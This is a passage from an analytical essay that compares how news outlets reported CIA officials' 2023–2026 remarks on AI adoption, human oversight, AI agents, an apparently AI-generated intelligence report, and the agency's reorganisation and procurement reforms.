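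Between mid-2024 and September 2025, the person's task in Raman's examples changed from checking a text to supervising a process. Her underlying claim stayed much the same. In 2023 she stressed human judgment and accountability, and in 2024 she said that AI would augment the workforce. She stated the claim most fully at the AWS Summit in June 2025, when she said that humans were the ones "taking on the risk", deciding the intent and making the decisions. She added that a human also decided "the level of oversight" and whether to intervene.

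If people choose the level of oversight, they can choose a low one. A manager who lets an agent submit routine forms without review has made a human decision, even though no human looks at the forms. Raman's principle therefore doesn't set a minimum amount of checking, although her remarks about forms and network security suggest one for those uses only.

"Taking on the risk" can also mean either answering for an AI error in a report, as the analyst may have to, or being harmed by it, as a source might be if the report exposes their identity. Holding the analyst responsible is reasonable only if the analyst had the time, training and information to find the error. Raman's concern with explainability and her insistence on training are partly about this.

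After Raman's run of conference talks, CIA Director Ratcliffe repeated the claim at the AWS Summit in June 2026, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow". He stressed speed more than Raman, who had said at Vanderbilt that she wanted the agency to move "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care". Ratcliffe said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course along the way, because no approach to new technology was free of risk.

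## How the press described the CIA's approach to AI

Journalists who covered Raman's talks mostly agree on what she said but emphasize different parts. Some headlines and opening lines also make stronger claims than any of her quoted statements.

### How a 2023 talk became a story about China

In its headline on Raman's September 2023 talk, Politico called AI both the CIA's biggest threat and its biggest resource. Ranking AI as the biggest threat requires comparing it with others, such as foreign spies or leaks by the agency's own staff, but Raman makes no such comparison in the remarks that Fox Business took from Politico's report. Ratcliffe came closest in June 2026, when he put emerging technologies "right up there with China as our top priority", though he was ranking the agency's priorities rather than the threats it faces.

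Fox Business focused its story on China, based on one short remark by Raman: "They are growing every which way". The remark does not make clear whether she meant China's research, its spending or its spies' use of AI. The article also quoted a Department of Homeland Security threat assessment, but the quoted passages refer to "adversaries" and "nation-states" without naming China.

*China's Artificial Intelligence Programs Pose A Threat to U.S. National Security*, an International Business Times UK article that closely follows the Fox Business one, strays even further from Raman's words. Its headline presents the threat as fact, and the article leaves out her one remark about China. Fox Business had listed sorting huge amounts of data among AI's "potential positives", but International Business Times UK wrote that AI "has allowed" US agents to do this. Both outlets placed Raman's comment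 about new "scale and speed", which was about threats, after a sentence on the CIA's planned chatbot, so it reads like praise for the chatbot.

### Three accounts of one talk

Three trade outlets covered Raman's session at the AWS Summit in June 2025. FedScoop and MeriTalk led with her enthusiasm for AI agents, and GovCIO Media & Research led with collaboration between humans and AI. Both choices were fair, since she had talked about both subjects. However, she named agents in answer to a question about which AI trend most excited her. Of the three outlets, only GovCIO Media & Research left out the question.

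The outlets also printed different versions of her main statement about responsibility.

| Outlet | Opening emphasis | Who takes the risk | What the human can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedScoop | Excitement about agents | Humans are "taking on the risk" | "whether to intervene, if possible" |
| MeriTalk | Agents for enterprise automation | Humans are "taking out the risk" | "whether to intervene, if possible" |
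| GovCIO Media & Research | Human-AI collaboration | A question: "who is taking on the risk"? | "whether to continue" |

MeriTalk probably misheard "taking on the risk" as "taking out the risk", which would mean that people remove the risk rather than accept it. The other two outlets both have "on". GovCIO Media & Research turned the statement into a question and answered it in its own words, saying that critical decisions remain "firmly in human hands".

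The words "if possible" matter more because they imply that a person sometimes can't intervene, for example when software blocks a network connection before anyone has seen the alert. The GovCIO version omits them, and GovCIO Media & Research later summed up the talk under the heading "Human oversight remains essential". Raman did argue for oversight, but readers of that summary would not learn that she also hinted at its limits.

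MeriTalk left out a different qualification, Raman's condition that a human should always review an agent's work at the crucial step. It defined agents as systems that work "with minimal human intervention," while FedScoop included her condition.

FedScoop also reported that Raman had "stopped short" of linking agents to intelligence missions. Her examples, the help desk and forms, support that. She did say that agents could contribute to the CIA's "cognitive aids", which might include tools for analysts, but FedScoop quoted the phrase without explaining it. FedScoop's observation applies only to agents, since GovCIO Media & Research quoted Raman, speaking of AI in general, as saying it could transform "some of the way that we do our trade craft".

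Press reports had also differed in their wording a year earlier. In June 2024, Raman said the CIA was "neck deep" in news stories and needed AI's help. MeriTalk ends the sentence with "manage", while FedScoop ends it with "triage". "Manage" is broader and could also cover storing, translating or summarising the stories. Raman used "triage" elsewhere in the same interview, so either ending is plausible. The difference changes little about the CIA's position, but it shows why a single word from a press report is weak evidence for a detailed claim.

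### Did Raman predict AI agents in espionage?

Two months before the AWS session, The Washington Times reported that Raman expected AI agents to be, in the reporter's words, "heavily involved in the espionage business". In the quotations that follow, she imagined "AI assistants" helping analysts get through large amounts of reporting, and AI "in the hands" of all intelligence officers. She did not use the words "agents" or "espionage" in those quotations, and her phrase "I can imagine" is weaker than a forecast.

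Raman was describing the analysis of material the CIA already has, whereas "espionage" suggests recruiting sources and stealing secrets. An assistant that reads thousands of reports might well be an agent in the technical sense, but Vanderbilt University's account of the talk doesn't mention agents. It mentions large-scale analysis and generating hypotheses, which fits the narrower reading.

In remarks quoted by The Washington Times in April and FedScoop in June, Raman discussed help for analysts at one event and office work at the other. Someone who read only that coverage could conclude that the CIA had retreated from using AI agents for spying to using them for paperwork, but her quoted words don't show such a change.

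### Michael Ellis and the first AI-generated report

Outlets disagreed about a speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. He spoke on 9 April 2026 at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

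Other outlets described the same intelligence report differently. Politico's article, which the blog Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called the intelligence report "autonomous". SCSP, the event's host, called it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the boldest claim and hedged only about whether the report was the first of its kind.

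These descriptions differ widely, since an analyst could have written an AI-assisted report with help from a chatbot, while nobody would have edited or checked a report with no human involvement. None of the four accounts quotes Ellis's description of the report. SCSP directs readers to videos of the summit, which may show what he said but can't show how the CIA made the report. The coverage doesn't identify the report's subject or the model that produced it, or establish whether any policymaker received it.

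The accounts also describe the CIA's roughly 300 AI projects differently. Defense One wrote that the agency "had" more than 300 in 2025, Politico wrote that it "tested" 300, and SCSP wrote that it was "managing" over 300. A project being tested may never reach an analyst, so the number is a poor measure of how much AI the CIA uses.

Ellis agreed with Raman that AI should help analysts rather than replace their judgment. He said that within a couple of years, AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software would help draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the CIA's standards, but would not "do the thinking". In Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), another edit of the Defense One story, the reporter adds that humans would still be "looped into the process".

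But drafting key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, involves some of the thinking. Suppose an analyst has mixed evidence that a government will call an early election. If the AI's draft describes the election as "likely", the analyst may correct a weak sentence and never ask whether "possible" would be more accurate. Liberty Nation's *CIA boasts an intelligence report has been written by AI*, an opinion piece, mocked Ellis's distinction on these grounds. The objection is good, although it is weaker if analysts reach their conclusions before asking for a draft. Raman's example from Vanderbilt, in which AI generates objections to an argument the analyst has already made, carries less of this risk.

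A panel at the SCSP summit discussed automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's confident output. In a separate session on analysis, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, said agencies should keep a human in the loop and let analysts experiment without passing unrefined output to policymakers.

Ellis's longer forecast went beyond Raman's public remarks. He said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents, whereas the agents Raman described in June 2025 filled in forms for an officer to submit. According to Politico, Ellis also promised that humans would make the "key decisions". It is unclear which decisions count as key, and therefore how much the agents could do alone.

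Ellis was also blunter about suppliers. Raman had spoken of companies mostly as partners, but he said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. He named no company, but reporters connected the remark to Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in court.

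Ellis said the CIA would not let companies dictate its "lawful use" of their products. If suppliers can't set limits, the main ones left are the law and the government's willingness to enforce it, which makes the legal and privacy review Raman described more important.

### Ratcliffe's "smart risks" and the reorganisation

Ratcliffe announced organisational changes as well as a change of tone in his speech on 30 June 2026. The CIA had turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation, which Gallina led when Raman worked for her, into a Directorate of Mission Systems. The new directorate concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure. It is not responsible for offensive cyber operations or for open-source intelligence, which many of Raman's examples were about.

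According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the offensive cyber work went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which the CIA had elevated to a mission centre. In his prepared text, Ratcliffe does not name a new office for open-source work or mention Raman's AI office. The date of the directorate's change is uncertain. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* appears to place it in 2025, but Ratcliffe calls it recent in his text, and Collins dates it to 2026.

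In February 2026, the CIA also announced a new framework for buying technology, with central vetting of suppliers and a quicker process for authorising new systems. Ratcliffe said that buying a new product had taken as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine months for a security assessment. The agency now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year.

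The Record reported this as a cut from nearly three years to about six months. The older figure includes the security assessment, but it is unclear from Ratcliffe's text whether the newer one does. If it doesn't, the fair comparison is between 24 months and six, which is still a large improvement. Six months was also a target for most purchases rather than an average the CIA had already reached.

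Raman had also wanted faster approval. At the AWS Summit in 2025, she said the CIA did not want to be "slowed down by an accreditation process", then added, "We also still need to be safe." Ratcliffe's plan to correct course along the way works well for a help-desk tool, which the agency can withdraw if it is bad, but less well for a tool that exposes a source's identity, because no later correction can undo the harm.

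Headlines emphasised the bolder parts of Ratcliffe's speech. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted his phrase about risk, and *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) stressed speed. FedScoop and The Record concentrated on the reorganisation, and neither quoted the line in his prepared text that only people can decide which path to follow. A year earlier, GovCIO Media & Research had made much the same idea the focus of its report on Raman. The difference between Raman and Ratcliffe therefore looks sharper in the coverage than in their own words.

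### What a difference between speakers can prove

Some of the difference in emphasis comes from their jobs. A director sets priorities for the whole agency and wants suppliers to know it is buying, while a chief AI officer has to explain how the tools work and what can go wrong. AI models also improved considerably between Raman's last known appearance and the 2026 speeches, which could make any official more ambitious.

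The contrast is also not simply between old and new leadership. Ratcliffe had been director since January 2025, so Raman gave all her talks that year under him. The fourth pillar she announced, which tied AI to the CIA's core missions, was already a step toward the approach Ellis later described.

The reorganisation and the purchasing rules are better evidence of a change in policy than phrases like "smart risks", because they change who does the work and how quickly a tool can reach an officer. They don't show that the CIA has relaxed human review. A rule letting an AI agent do something that previously needed an officer's approval, such as blocking a network connection, would be evidence of that, but no such rule was announced in these speeches.

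### Legal and privacy review

Raman's main assurance about oversight was that she worked with the CIA's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties office. At Vanderbilt, she added that the agency knew when it needed a human in the loop to keep AI in line with "our laws". These are sensible safeguards, but the lawyers and the privacy office are both part of the CIA, and the value of the safeguards depends on whether those offices can refuse a project that senior officials want.

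Tim Weiner, a journalist and historian of the CIA, gave a reason to doubt this in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). He called Ratcliffe and the heads of the Pentagon and the FBI "sycophants" who would tell the president what he wanted to hear and keep necessary but unwelcome facts from him. Weiner was criticising the agencies' leaders in general, not their oversight of AI, and a compliant director's lawyers may still object. Even so, internal review is weaker if the person at the top is unwilling to hear bad news. Legal review also takes time, and Ratcliffe has complained of a CIA culture that put "process over speed".

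Reporters could not test either view because they had no access to the reviews or the tools under review. They could quote Raman saying that the reviews existed. Ellis said how many AI projects the CIA had, but the reports of his speech don't say how many of them the lawyers or privacy officers had changed or stopped. The CIA could probably publish that number without revealing what any of the projects did.
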